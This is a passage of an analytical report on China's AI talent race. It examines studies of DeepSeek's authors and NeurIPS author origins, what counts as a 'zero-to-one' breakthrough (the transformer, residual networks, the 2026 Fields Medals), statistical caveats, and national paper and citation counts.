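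Analysts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's AI Talent Race* (2026) explained why companies recruit early. Guo, of the research firm Hutong Research, said companies cannot predict where AI is going, so they search widely and sign people whose abilities are still unclear, for fear of missing someone who changes the field. Early offers may also keep people from leaving for the United States. Wang, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, said the market values exceptional mathematical and algorithmic ability far more than a recent graduate's familiarity with established models. Su, of the Economist Intelligence Unit, said the enormous salaries in the news are exceptions.

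If Guo is right, companies make many inexpensive bets and expect most of them to fail, much as the Olympiad track does. But companies bear the losses from their failed bets themselves, whereas the Olympiad track leaves them to the pupils.

Companies also hire experienced researchers when they can. Tencent hired two Tsinghua graduates who had worked at OpenAI. ByteDance recruited a researcher back to China from Google and within a year had a video-generation tool that Hollywood studios use, according to To Vima. Researchers often move between Chinese companies, much as they do in California. Chinese AI and chip firms give engineers shares to keep them, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

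### The people behind DeepSeek

Outsiders have studied DeepSeek's staff more closely than any other company's, because its technical reports list everyone who contributed. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the institutions of 201 of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. It uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that records the institution each author listed on each paper. Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had listed only Chinese institutions. Another 49 had listed an American institution at some point, 31 of them for a single year.

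The same two researchers extended the study in June 2026 to seven papers, up to the one on DeepSeek's V4 model. Their update, published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, covers 356 authors. Of the 271 whose institutions they could trace, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and ten of them had never worked or studied abroad. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

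Johnston and Zegart conclude that China now trains leading AI researchers who never pass through the United States, and the evidence supports them. At one company at or near the front of the field, more than half of the traceable authors had no recorded time abroad. But several weaknesses in the data make the finer details less certain.

The lists of names in the first reports include people other than researchers. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 197 people, about a quarter of whom worked on data labelling or on business and compliance. OpenAlex records begin with a person's first publication, so they often omit the university where that person earned a first degree.

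Many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet, so software that assigns papers to authors sometimes attributes one person's career to another. This probably happened in the 2025 study, which placed some current DeepSeek authors at American medical institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital. It also counted Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who had moved back and forth between China and the United States, but according to published profiles he studied and built his business in Hangzhou. Such errors can attribute foreign careers to people who never left China, so the true share with no time abroad may be higher than 53.5%.

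The same problem weakens the finding that the 49 people with American ties in the 2025 study averaged 2,168 citations, about twice the average for the whole group. Zegart and Johnston regard these people as the most accomplished, which may be true. Strong students are more likely to get places abroad, and American training may have improved them further. But a record that wrongly combines two people gains both citations and a foreign institution, which would produce the same pattern.

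Zegart and Johnston disputed press accounts that described DeepSeek's staff as young and inexperienced. They compared the staff with the 265 people listed on the safety report for OpenAI's o1 model. DeepSeek's core group of 31 had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the OpenAI list. The median for all the DeepSeek authors was only 249, so the company's advantage was in its core group. By June 2026 the median for the full, larger group had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own papers.

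Another press claim is that DeepSeek's team came almost entirely from the special science classes of elite schools. The 2025 study has no data on schools, but its list of universities and institutes makes the claim doubtful. The largest source was the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national network of research institutes, with 53 of the 211 authors analyzed. Peking University had 21, Tsinghua 16, and Sun Yat-sen and Nanjing universities 10 each. Peking and Tsinghua together accounted for fewer than one in five authors, even if nobody belonged to both. In all, the authors listed 368 different Chinese institutions.

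These numbers are stronger evidence against a company staffed mainly by Yao Class graduates than against one staffed by former pupils of special school classes, because those pupils go on to many universities. Some authors may also have earned their first degrees at Tsinghua or Peking and published only later, from another institution. The claim could be closer to the truth for the core group than for all 356 authors, but nobody has published the school records needed to settle it.

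### Where the authors of leading papers work

To get a national picture, researchers usually trace where people who publish at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference, studied and now work. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Its first edition randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019 and traced all 675 authors. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeated the exercise for 2022 and found that the United States was still the leading place for these researchers to work.

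After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers accepted at the 2025 conference, or about 40%. For the first time, more of them worked in China (41%, up from 27% in 2022) than in the United States (34%, down from 46%). The proportion with a first degree from a Chinese university rose from 46% to 57%, while the proportion with an American one fell to 13%.

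China's gain came in roughly equal parts from Chinese universities educating more of the authors and from more of those people working in China. The proportion working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. China-educated people working in China made up about 26% of all authors in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57%, this group would have made up about 33% of authors in 2025.

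The Carnegie Endowment researchers suggest that more people stay because China's AI industry has plenty of jobs and American visa rules have become stricter, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) summarises a Washington Post article in which Ma called on the United States to repeal a presidential order from Donald Trump's first term that keeps some of these students out.

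The same study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China "in 2025". Allowing for rounding, these figures match the number of authors working in each country minus the number who took a first degree there. They therefore count moves over whole careers, some made decades ago, rather than one year's migration. Roughly 1,800 China-educated authors in this sample work outside China.

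Very few researchers educated elsewhere have moved to China. If 69% of the China-educated authors work in China, then all but about 100 of the roughly 4,200 authors there (about 97%) took their first degree in the country. That fits a study described in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which found that special visas and research grants have not attracted many foreign researchers. For every American-educated author working in China, 30 China-educated authors work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

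The United States depends far more on researchers educated elsewhere, most of all in China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the Paulson Institute's estimate that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations came from China. That share then rose by four percentage points, to about 42% in 2025, while the Carnegie Endowment figures imply that only about 34% of these researchers had American first degrees.

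### Why the counts differ

Several organisations have counted NeurIPS authors, and their results differ slightly. *China is winning the AI talent race* (The Economist, 2026) found that more lead authors worked in China than in the United States or Europe. It also found that 51% of the 2025 researchers had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, and that nine of the ten universities that had educated the most researchers were Chinese. According to 凤凰网, Tsinghua had educated 4% and MIT 1%.

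| Conference | Who was counted | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 authors (MacroPolo) | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | smaller random sample (MacroPolo, as given by Carnegie China) | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| 2025 | 10,280 authors (Carnegie China) | 57% | 41% | 34% |
| 2025 | lead authors (The Economist) | 51% | more than in the US | fewer than in China |

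The lead author of a machine-learning paper is normally the person who did most of the work. Counting only lead authors gives every paper the same weight, while counting all authors gives a 20-author paper 20 times the weight of a single-author one. The six-point difference between 51% and 57% may therefore mean that China-educated people appear a little more often as supporting authors, and it may also reflect different ways of tracing people. The Economist's 29% for 2019 matches the figure in MacroPolo's first edition, which counted all authors. If it came from there, the comparison between 2019 and 2025 mixes the two methods and slightly understates the rise.

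Figures for the 2022 conference also differ. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reported that 42% of authors worked at American institutions and 28% at Chinese ones, while Carnegie China gives 46% and 27%. Neither publication explains the difference, but it is small compared with the change since 2022, and China has overtaken the United States whichever figures are used.

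Larger samples reduce chance errors. With 675 people, a figure such as 29% could be off by three or four points through luck alone, and with 10,280 by less than one. But the 2025 sample may have a bias that its size cannot remove. Stan explains that Ma and Yang took career histories that researchers had entered themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions to the conference, and processed them using AI tools with human checks. They could include only people with usable histories. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully than those in another, the result will favour that country however large the sample is.

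Rankings of institutions are even more sensitive to the method. Google led the 2022 ranking, while the Carnegie Endowment researchers put Peking University first in 2025, ahead of Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analysed author affiliations on all the accepted papers. According to KrASIA, it ranked Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third. Universities have an advantage in these rankings because their doctoral students publish many papers. Doctoral students in Beijing also count as working in China, although they have yet to decide where to spend their careers, so some of the 69% who "stayed" may still leave.

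Assigning researchers to countries can also be awkward. He Kaiming won a national physics Olympiad prize that got him into Tsinghua without the gaokao, and later took a doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. The ResNet paper is the most cited of the century, according to a count by *Nature* that 凤凰网 mentions. He now teaches at MIT and works part-time for Google DeepMind. ResNet counts as Chinese if work is classified by where it was done, but as American if it is classified by the employer's headquarters.

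China's lead over the United States is much larger in total AI researchers than among NeurIPS authors, where it is only about six to five. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* notes that China has more than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. Together, these figures imply that an active researcher in the United States is about three times as likely as one in China to have a NeurIPS paper. This estimate is rough, since Digital Science and the conference define a researcher differently, but it suggests that much of China's advantage in numbers comes from researchers whose work is below the level NeurIPS accepts.

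### Have researchers left the United States for China?

The Hoover researchers found that most DeepSeek authors with American experience had gone to China, and warned that the United States trains people who leave. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment seem to have reached the opposite conclusion after following up on the 675 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were studying or working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

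Both findings can be true because the two studies sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in the United States and counted how many had left. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company and looked at where they had been before. Someone who studied in California and stayed there was very unlikely to become a DeepSeek author, so the second group consists largely of people who had already chosen China. If the ten who moved had all joined one Chinese laboratory, a study of its staff would have found that 100% of its American-trained members had gone to China, although 87% of the original group never moved.

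Sheehan and Zhuang's method is the right one for measuring how often researchers leave the United States. Its main weakness is the small sample. With 100 people, the true proportion who stayed could plausibly be between about 79% and 93%. Sheehan and Zhuang also counted anyone at an organisation with American headquarters as being at an American institution. A researcher in Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 2019 could therefore be among the 100 and count as having stayed without ever having lived in the United States.

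Of those who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at the largest technology firms, and 40 were professors. They stayed through years of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and criminal cases against Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

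The ten who returned have been influential. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot, another founded a different company, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. Moonshot now employs many people who have never left China, so the percentage who return can understate one returnee's effect on a national industry.

Sheehan and Zhuang's figure is also consistent with the rise in the share of China-educated authors who work in China, from 37% in 2019 to 69% in 2025. In 2019, 56% were at American institutions. If very few people moved back, most of the change must come from younger researchers who did not go abroad. More than half of DeepSeek's traceable authors have no foreign institution on record, and both this and the age of the interns Lambert's party met are consistent with that explanation. Sheehan and Zhuang worried more about the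 United States losing new arrivals than about losing the people it already had.

Roughly three in ten of China's elite graduates work abroad, so anything new they start there will count as American, Singaporean or British research. Chinese laboratories increasingly employ researchers trained in China, which makes their output a better test of Chinese training than it was in 2019. However, most of the young researchers have had only a few years to start something new.

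### What a conference count misses

People at closed laboratories publish little, so a count of conference authors probably misses many of the researchers who build the strongest American models. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. According to 凤凰网, half the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China. The two figures differ so much partly because a contributor list for a big product covers hundreds of people in many kinds of work, while Meta's list named a small group of expensive recruits. Both suggest that China-educated researchers help run American frontier laboratories, but neither is a reliable estimate of their share.

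Chinese laboratories also rely on technical reports, so conference papers do not capture all of their work. More than one laboratory told Lambert's group that looking for ideas at conferences had become a waste of time because submission and review take so long, Interconnected reports. Conference authorship therefore represents university research better than company research. It probably understates American research more than Chinese research, because Chinese companies publish more of what they do and let student interns publish with their universities.

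A 2026 dispute over whether NeurIPS should accept papers from institutions under American sanctions may also distort later counts. If Chinese researchers submit fewer papers, because of rules or in protest, China's share of NeurIPS authors will fall even if none of them moves or does worse research. Anyone comparing later years with 2025, before the dispute, would need to check other conferences as well.

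"Elite" has also become a broader category. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025, so authors in the 2025 sample belong to a much larger group than those in the 2019 sample, although the Carnegie Endowment researchers call them the "Navy Seals" of the field. Counting authors also ignores differences in the importance of accepted papers. The Google researchers who presented the transformer at NeurIPS in 2017 would have counted the same as researchers whose paper made an existing network slightly more accurate.

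## What counts as a "zero-to-one" result

Judging whether Chinese researchers produce zero-to-one work requires a definition precise enough to apply to particular results. People use the phrase to mean at least four things: that a result was new, that it came first, that many others adopted it, or that it gave a whole field a new way of working. The most famous breakthroughs have all four properties, which makes it easy to switch meanings in the middle of an argument.

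### Four meanings of a breakthrough

A result's novelty at publication is how much it differs from what its field already knew. Priority belongs to whoever did something first, however small. Influence is the use other people make of a result. A result founds a paradigm when it gives a field the shared problems and methods that most of its members then work on and with.

A paper can be new to most of its readers and change its field without being first, as happened with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The method works out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, so that a program can adjust all the weights at once. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the underlying algorithm in a master's thesis in 1970, without neural networks in mind, and for years his work had little influence on AI. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton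 and Ronald Williams persuaded AI researchers to use the method with a paper in *Nature*.

Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics, published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866. The experiments were new, but biologists took almost no notice until 1900, when other botanists reached the same results. Anyone judging by influence in 1890 would have dismissed the work. A result can also be a first but have very little novelty. In 2002 Yasumasa Kanada's team in Tokyo became the first to calculate more than a trillion digits of pi, using formulas of a kind that mathematicians had known since 1706.

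Influence is the easiest of the four to count, because papers cite one another. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025), a news analysis for *Nature*, lists the top 25. According to Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century*, the list leaves out the discoveries behind mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing and the detection of gravitational waves. Most of the 25 papers describe methods or software. The second most-cited is a 2001 guide to analysing gene-activity data, which explained a calculation that an equipment maker had already described in a customer manual. Biologists cite the guide because they use the calculation every day.

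Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguished novelty from influence when a Shanghai newspaper asked him about DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025. In CSET's translation, *The Scientists Most Needed Today*, Poo says backpropagation and the transformer set off the two recent revolutions in AI. By contrast, he describes R1 as development "from 1 to 100" at unprecedented speed, and adds that such development may matter more than going from 0 to 1. On this view, a country could be weak in zero-to-one work and still have the greater effect on the world.

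The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern meaning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm begins with an achievement striking enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. They then do "normal science", solving puzzles within the paradigm's rules. If results that do not fit pile up, the field may enter a crisis and adopt a new paradigm. Kuhn thought that most scientists spend their whole careers on normal science, and that its detailed work exposes the results that do not fit. By this standard nearly all American AI researchers do one-to-ten work too, so the claim about China can only be that exceptions are rarer there.

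Researchers can't found a paradigm without influencing others, but they don't have to be first. AlexNet, which Hinton and two students built in 2012 to recognise objects in photographs, ranks eighth on the *Nature* list, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. Its type of neural network dated from the 1980s, and other groups had already trained such networks on graphics chips. But AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years most computer vision researchers had given up their older methods.

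Thiel had products in mind, and a product can be new without new science. ChatGPT used training methods that OpenAI had already published, and few researchers would have called it a scientific advance in November 2022, but it created a kind of product that hundreds of millions of people had never used before.

### Originality and basic research

Chinese policy often treats original work and basic research as the same thing, and the title of the ministries' 2020 plan joins them in one phrase. In Sinification's translation, Huang Ping, who advises China to concentrate on going from 1 to 10, defines original innovation as creating something from nothing and says it generally comes from a sustained and disinterested pursuit of truth.

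Governments that compile research statistics use definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, and applied research seeks it for a practical purpose. These definitions concern the aim of the work, while "zero to one" describes its result. The transformer was applied research that founded a paradigm, since it came from a company's effort to improve machine translation. Measuring the mass of a known particle to one more decimal place is basic research, but it is one-to-ten work. Louis Pasteur helped to found microbiology by studying fermentation, partly to help makers of beer and wine.

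Huang may be right that disinterested research produces more than its share of new beginnings. But that is a claim about causes, and it can't be tested if the definition of "zero-to-one" assumes it. Such a definition would also lead readers to overlook any original work that Chinese companies did for commercial reasons.

### The transformer

Earlier translation programs read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, a mechanism that let the program look back at the words that mattered most for the next word of the translation. *Attention Is All You Need*, which eight Google researchers published in 2017, dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention to relate words to one another. Since the new program could process all the words at once, it trained much faster on chips that do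 many calculations in parallel.

The transformer was therefore new because it used attention, a three-year-old technique, without the recurrent networks it had been paired with, and it was surprising that this worked. "Attention Is All You Need" has a strong claim to priority for the complete design, although the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that he published a close relative in 1991. Nobody disputes the paper's influence, but it was mainly about translation, and other people helped to turn the design into a paradigm. In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT showed that a transformer trained on a large body of general text could then learn many different tasks, and most of the field organised itself around that idea only in the following years. A reviewer in 2017 could have recognised that the design was new but could not have known that it would lead to a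 new paradigm.

### Residual networks

Neural networks process information in layers. Past a certain depth, they did worse, although by 2015 researchers expected deeper networks to do better. They did worse even on the examples used to train them, so memorising those examples too closely could not be the cause. He Kaiming, Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, found a simple remedy called ResNet (short for residual network), which IEEE's *Residual neural networks* describes. They added a shortcut that carries a block's input, *x*, straight to its output. The block computes *F*(*x*) + *x*, so its layers have to learn only the change, *F*(*x*), to make to the input. If no change is best, they can push *F* towards zero, whereas ordinary layers would have to learn to reproduce their input exactly. With networks up to 152 layers deep, the team won the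 2015 ImageNet competition, where the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses for only 3.57% of the images.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" was clearly influential, but it is less clear that it came first. A few months earlier, Schmidhuber and two colleagues in Switzerland had published "highway networks", which also had shortcuts but used extra learned gates to control how much passed through them. Kaiming He and his colleagues removed the gates, and their simpler version was the one that spread. The paper leads the *Nature* list, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, according to Slashdot. Victoria Bela of the *South China Morning Post* writes that it helped to pave the way for ChatGPT and for AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Every layer of a standard transformer, the usual example of an American breakthrough,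 contains the same kind of shortcut that He's team used in Beijing.

Residual networks did not found a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, because AlexNet had already moved computer vision to deep neural networks. But they made it practical to train networks hundreds of layers deep, and a large body of research followed. Reserving "zero to one" for new paradigms would exclude residual networks and most of the other famous results in AI. Residual networks do qualify if opening a line of research is enough, though some of the credit belongs to highway networks.

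### Four meanings of "Chinese"

A result can be called Chinese because of its authors' nationality, where they took their first degrees, where they worked, or who funded the work. First degrees are evidence about schools and universities, workplaces about laboratories, and funding about who was willing to take the risk. Nationality is a legal status and reveals little about any of these, and ancestry reveals even less. NPR's *In a first, Chinese woman wins the prestigious Fields Medal* (2026) notes that Terence Tao, who is ethnic Chinese and was born in Australia, won the medal in 2006. Chinese institutions had no part in his schooling.

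| Result | Nationality | First degree | Workplace | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | none of the eight authors Chinese | none in China | Google, mainly in California | Google |
| Residual networks (2015) | all four authors Chinese | all four in China | Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing | Microsoft |
| Wang and Zahl's proof (2025) | Wang Chinese | Wang in China | New York and Vancouver | American and Canadian grants |
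| Deng, Hani and Ma's proof (2025) | Deng Chinese | Deng in the United States | American universities | American grants |

The transformer is American because of where its authors worked and who paid them. Six of the eight were born outside the United States, and only one, Noam Shazeer, had a first degree from an American university. By the same test, the United States can also take credit for residual networks, because American companies paid for both inventions. But changing the test for each result can make any country look unoriginal. For example, it is inconsistent to deny China credit for residual networks because Microsoft is American, and then for Wang's proof because Wang worked in New York, even though China educated the researchers in both cases.

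Residual networks are especially useful evidence because the researchers who developed them had gone through Chinese schools and universities and were working in Beijing, but in a laboratory run by an American company. Their success is hard to explain if Chinese education or culture prevents original work, though Chinese-run laboratories might still prevent it.

### The 2026 Fields Medals

The Fields Medal goes to two to four mathematicians under 40 every four years. On 23 July 2026, Wang Hong and Deng Yu became the first citizens of the People's Republic of China to receive it in its 90-year history (University of Chicago, 2026). Both entered Peking University in 2007.

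They got there by different routes. Deng took the competition track, won gold at the 2006 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned automatic admission. Wang, who had no formal Olympiad training, skipped two grades and entered at 16 to study earth and space sciences, then transferred to mathematics, according to Xinhua's *From Chinese classrooms to Fields Medal* (2026).

Wang's official citation, reproduced by Duong and Sumner (2026) in *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World's Top Mathematicians*, covers several results in harmonic analysis, a field that grew out of the study of waves. The best known concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment of length one pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but mathematicians conjectured that in ordinary space it must still be three-dimensional in a precise sense. Wang and Zahl (2025) proved this in *Volume estimates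 for unions of convex sets, and the Kakeya set conjecture*. They replaced the segments with thin tubes and asked how much space the tubes must fill. Starting from a weak lower bound based on an older argument of Thomas Wolff's, they showed that any such bound implies a slightly better one, and repeated the step until they could improve it no further. The paper discusses a strategy that Nets Katz and Tao devised and Tao described publicly in 2014.

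Wang did this work in the United States. She earned a bachelor's degree at Peking University in 2011, a master's in France in 2014 and a doctorate at MIT in 2019. *From Fields Medal to AI breakthroughs* (Chen, 2026) reports that she then worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the University of California, Los Angeles, and, from 2023, New York University. The Kakeya paper lists New York University for Wang and the University of British Columbia for Joshua Zahl, and acknowledges funding from the American and Canadian governments.

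Deng's best-known result solves part of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900, which was to prove that the laws of fluids follow from the motion of atoms, by way of Ludwig Boltzmann's equation for the statistics of gas particles. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved the step from particles to Boltzmann's equation, but only for very short times, because particles that have collided are no longer independent of one another. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, completed the derivation from particles to fluids for particles that behave like tiny billiard balls, and for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution. They recorded every possible history of collisions and cut the complicated ones into pieces small enough to estimate.

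Searcy (2026), in *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics*, traces the cutting idea to 2021, when Deng was visiting Brown University in Rhode Island. Quanta Magazine's *Amid Life's Chaos, a Meticulous Mathematician Finds Stability* (2026) reports that he had found the broader subject at MIT, at a talk by the visiting mathematician Andrea Nahmod. Deng taught at the University of Southern California from 2018 to 2024, and USC Dornsife (2026) says he did the prize-winning research there. Zaher Hani is at the University of Michigan, and American grants supported the project.

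Several institutions have claimed a share of the credit. Efim Zelmanov, an earlier medallist, says in Xinhua's *Chinese mathematicians Deng Yu, Wang Hong awarded Fields Medals* (2026) that both winners completed the essential part of their education in China. MIT News' *Yu Deng ’11 and Hong Wang PhD ’19 awarded Fields Medal* (2026) calls them "MIT-trained". Chen reports that Tian Gang, a mathematician at Peking University, said they made their landmark discoveries overseas but received their undergraduate training in China. The claim about undergraduate training is only half true for Deng, who left Peking University after two years and took his bachelor's degree at MIT in 2011.

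Classifying by first degree makes Wang China-educated but not Deng, which seems unfair because Deng attended school and university in China until about the age of 20. Both medals count as Chinese by nationality, but neither does by workplace or funder. Y. Tony Yang of George Washington University wrote in Asia Times that "three or four national flags" could fit the two careers. In Yang's account, China supplied the early training, while research centres in other countries supplied the mentors and the tolerance for years of failure.

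The medals are strong evidence against the idea that Chinese schooling leaves people unable to do deep original work, but both winners finished their training abroad and stayed there. It also isn't obvious that the work is zero-to-one. Both proofs were clearly the first to settle their questions, but mathematicians had been asking those questions for decades, and Kuhn might have called them puzzles of the highest difficulty. The methods may matter more than the results in the long run. Duong and Sumner write that the Kakeya proof has opened the way to many other theorems, and a colleague told Quanta Magazine that Deng and Hani developed their technique for waves "from scratch".

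### The small-numbers problem

Arguments about originality usually rest on a short list of famous papers, few or none of them Chinese. Such a list can be weak evidence because a country may be missing from it by chance. Suppose a field sees five founding results in some period, and a country does 20% of the research that could produce them. If its researchers are exactly as original as everyone else, each result has a probability of 0.8 of coming from elsewhere, and the country has none of the five with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. At a share of 40%, the probability is 0.6^5, or about 8%. For *n* results and a share *p*, the formula is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

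If the country's researchers were only half as likely as others to produce a founding result, a country with 20% of the research would account for one founding result in nine on average, and the chance that it had none of the five would be about 55%. An empty list is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely as it would be if the researchers were equally original, which should change a careful reader's opinion very little. At a 40% share, an empty list is about three times as likely, which is better evidence but still far from proof. A list with exactly one paper from the country is almost no evidence either way at a 20% share, since its probability is 41% if the researchers are equally original and 35% if they are half as original. For equally original researchers, the chance of an empty list falls below 5% only when there are at least 14 founding results at a 20% share, or six at 40%.

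The calculation assumes that the share is known and that the events are independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. The share should be the one at the time of the research, because China's share of NeurIPS authors rose from 11% in 2019 to 41% in 2025. A country with a constant 11% share would have none of five founding results 56% of the time. Judging papers from before 2020 by today's 41% makes China's record look much worse than it was. But conference authors may be a poor guide to the research that could have produced a breakthrough, especially if breakthroughs need more computing power than most authors have.

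Founding results also come in clusters, because a laboratory that has just produced one attracts the people and money to produce another. If five results came from three independent sources, a country with a 20% share would miss all of them 51% of the time, compared with 33% if all five were independent. People usually choose the list of founding results years later, when they know which papers became famous. Whether the list includes residual networks can decide whether China's count is one or zero.

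The Fields Medals show why a few prizes are weak evidence about a country's research. Nobody from the People's Republic of China won one in the award's first 90 years, and then in July 2026 two of the four medals went to its citizens. Both winners had started university 19 years earlier, so a sudden change in China's teaching can't explain the result. It would be wrong to judge Chinese mathematics by the 90 years without a medal, or to conclude from 2026 that China now produces half of the world's best mathematicians. A single case can disprove the claim that Chinese researchers never do zero-to-one work, but showing that they do it rarely, or as often as others, takes many more cases and a comparison with how much research they do.

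### A workable definition

The most useful definition for AI counts a result as zero-to-one if it gave its field a new problem, method or kind of product, and people outside the original group then built a line of research or a market on it. A later version of an idea can still qualify if it added something substantial and few people had noticed the earlier one. Founding a paradigm is a higher standard, which the transformer meets and residual networks do not. The research can be basic or applied.

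The transformer and residual networks both qualify under this definition. The two medal-winning proofs may too, depending on how other mathematicians respond to their methods. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's published methods have to meet the same two conditions. The definition's main drawback is that influence takes years to appear, so any count will tend to miss the newest work, done when China's share of researchers was largest.

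The claim needs separate tests for laboratories in China and for people educated there. For laboratories, it would gain support if China-based researchers had a clearly smaller share of field-opening results than of other good research done in the same years with similar money and computing power. It would lose support if the two shares were about equal, or if the gap disappeared once recent work had time to attract followers. The comparison would need hundreds of results, which is why researchers use statistical measures of novelty. High benchmark scores, large citation totals and spending on basic research cannot settle whether the claim is true, because a country can have all of them while doing mostly one-to-ten work.

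The best way to test the effect of education is to compare China-educated researchers abroad with colleagues educated elsewhere who work in the same laboratories, with the same computers and managers. If the China-educated researchers opened new lines of research less often, their training would be a plausible cause. If they did so as often as their colleagues, but researchers in China did so less often, the cause would more likely be the laboratories or which people chose to leave.

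## What paper and citation counts show

A few famous results are too small a sample to test the claim about Chinese laboratories. Analysts count each country's papers and citations using databases that hold tens of millions of papers. China leads most of these counts, both in AI and in science as a whole. The meaning of this lead depends partly on how analysts treat joint papers and partly on who cites the work.

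### China's share of science

Many papers have authors in several countries. If two people in the United States and one in China write a paper together, whole counting gives each country one paper, while fractional counting gives the United States two-thirds of a paper and China one-third. Some analysts give the paper to the country where the first author works. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) points out that countries whose researchers often work with foreigners do better under whole counting than under fractional counting. Whole counting can also produce national shares that add up to more than 100%.

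Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) ranks countries by their number of papers in the most-cited 10% worldwide, using fractional counting. *Despite High Spending, Japan Trails Global Leaders in Top-Cited Science Papers* (Nippon.com) gives the 2026 results for natural science: China averaged 84,392 such papers a year from 2022 to 2024, the United States 29,911 and Britain 7,696. According to 凤凰网, China's share was 40.6% and the American share 14.4%. China also has a wide lead in the most-cited 1%. The Chinese newspaper *Reference News* (2026) reports that China overtook the United States in total papers in 2017, in the top 10% in 2018 and in the top 1% in 2019.

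*超越科研排名，如何理解中国基础研究的发展？* (Hou Huijing and Li Sihui, 2026) summarises a study of basic research led by a centre at Wuhan University. In 2024 China published 32.6% of the world's basic research papers, up from 0.9% in 1985, and the United States published 18.9%. Of the most-cited 0.1% of papers, China had 44.1%, the United States 40.9% and the European Union 30.3%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the study must credit some papers to more than one of them. China's lead is much narrower here than in NISTEP's top 10%. The counting rule probably explains some of the difference, and American research may also be stronger at the very top.

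Counts of papers in leading journals depend on which journals they include. The Nature Index, compiled by the publisher of *Nature*, uses fractional counting and now covers 177 journals and one conference (Library Learning Space, 2026). China ranks first, ahead of the United States and Germany, and its output rose by 22.4% between 2024 and 2025 (Xinhua, *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research*, 2026). Because the index covers only one conference, it misses most of the best AI research. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, cites an estimate by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao that China produced over 35% of papers in top-tier journals in 2022 and the United States about 25%. But the United States still publishes the most papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*.

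### China's share of AI research

The data company Digital Science counted about 60,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024, up from just under 10,000 in 2000. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) states that China published as many as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, and received more than 40% of the world's citations. The announcement does not explain how the company divided joint papers among countries.

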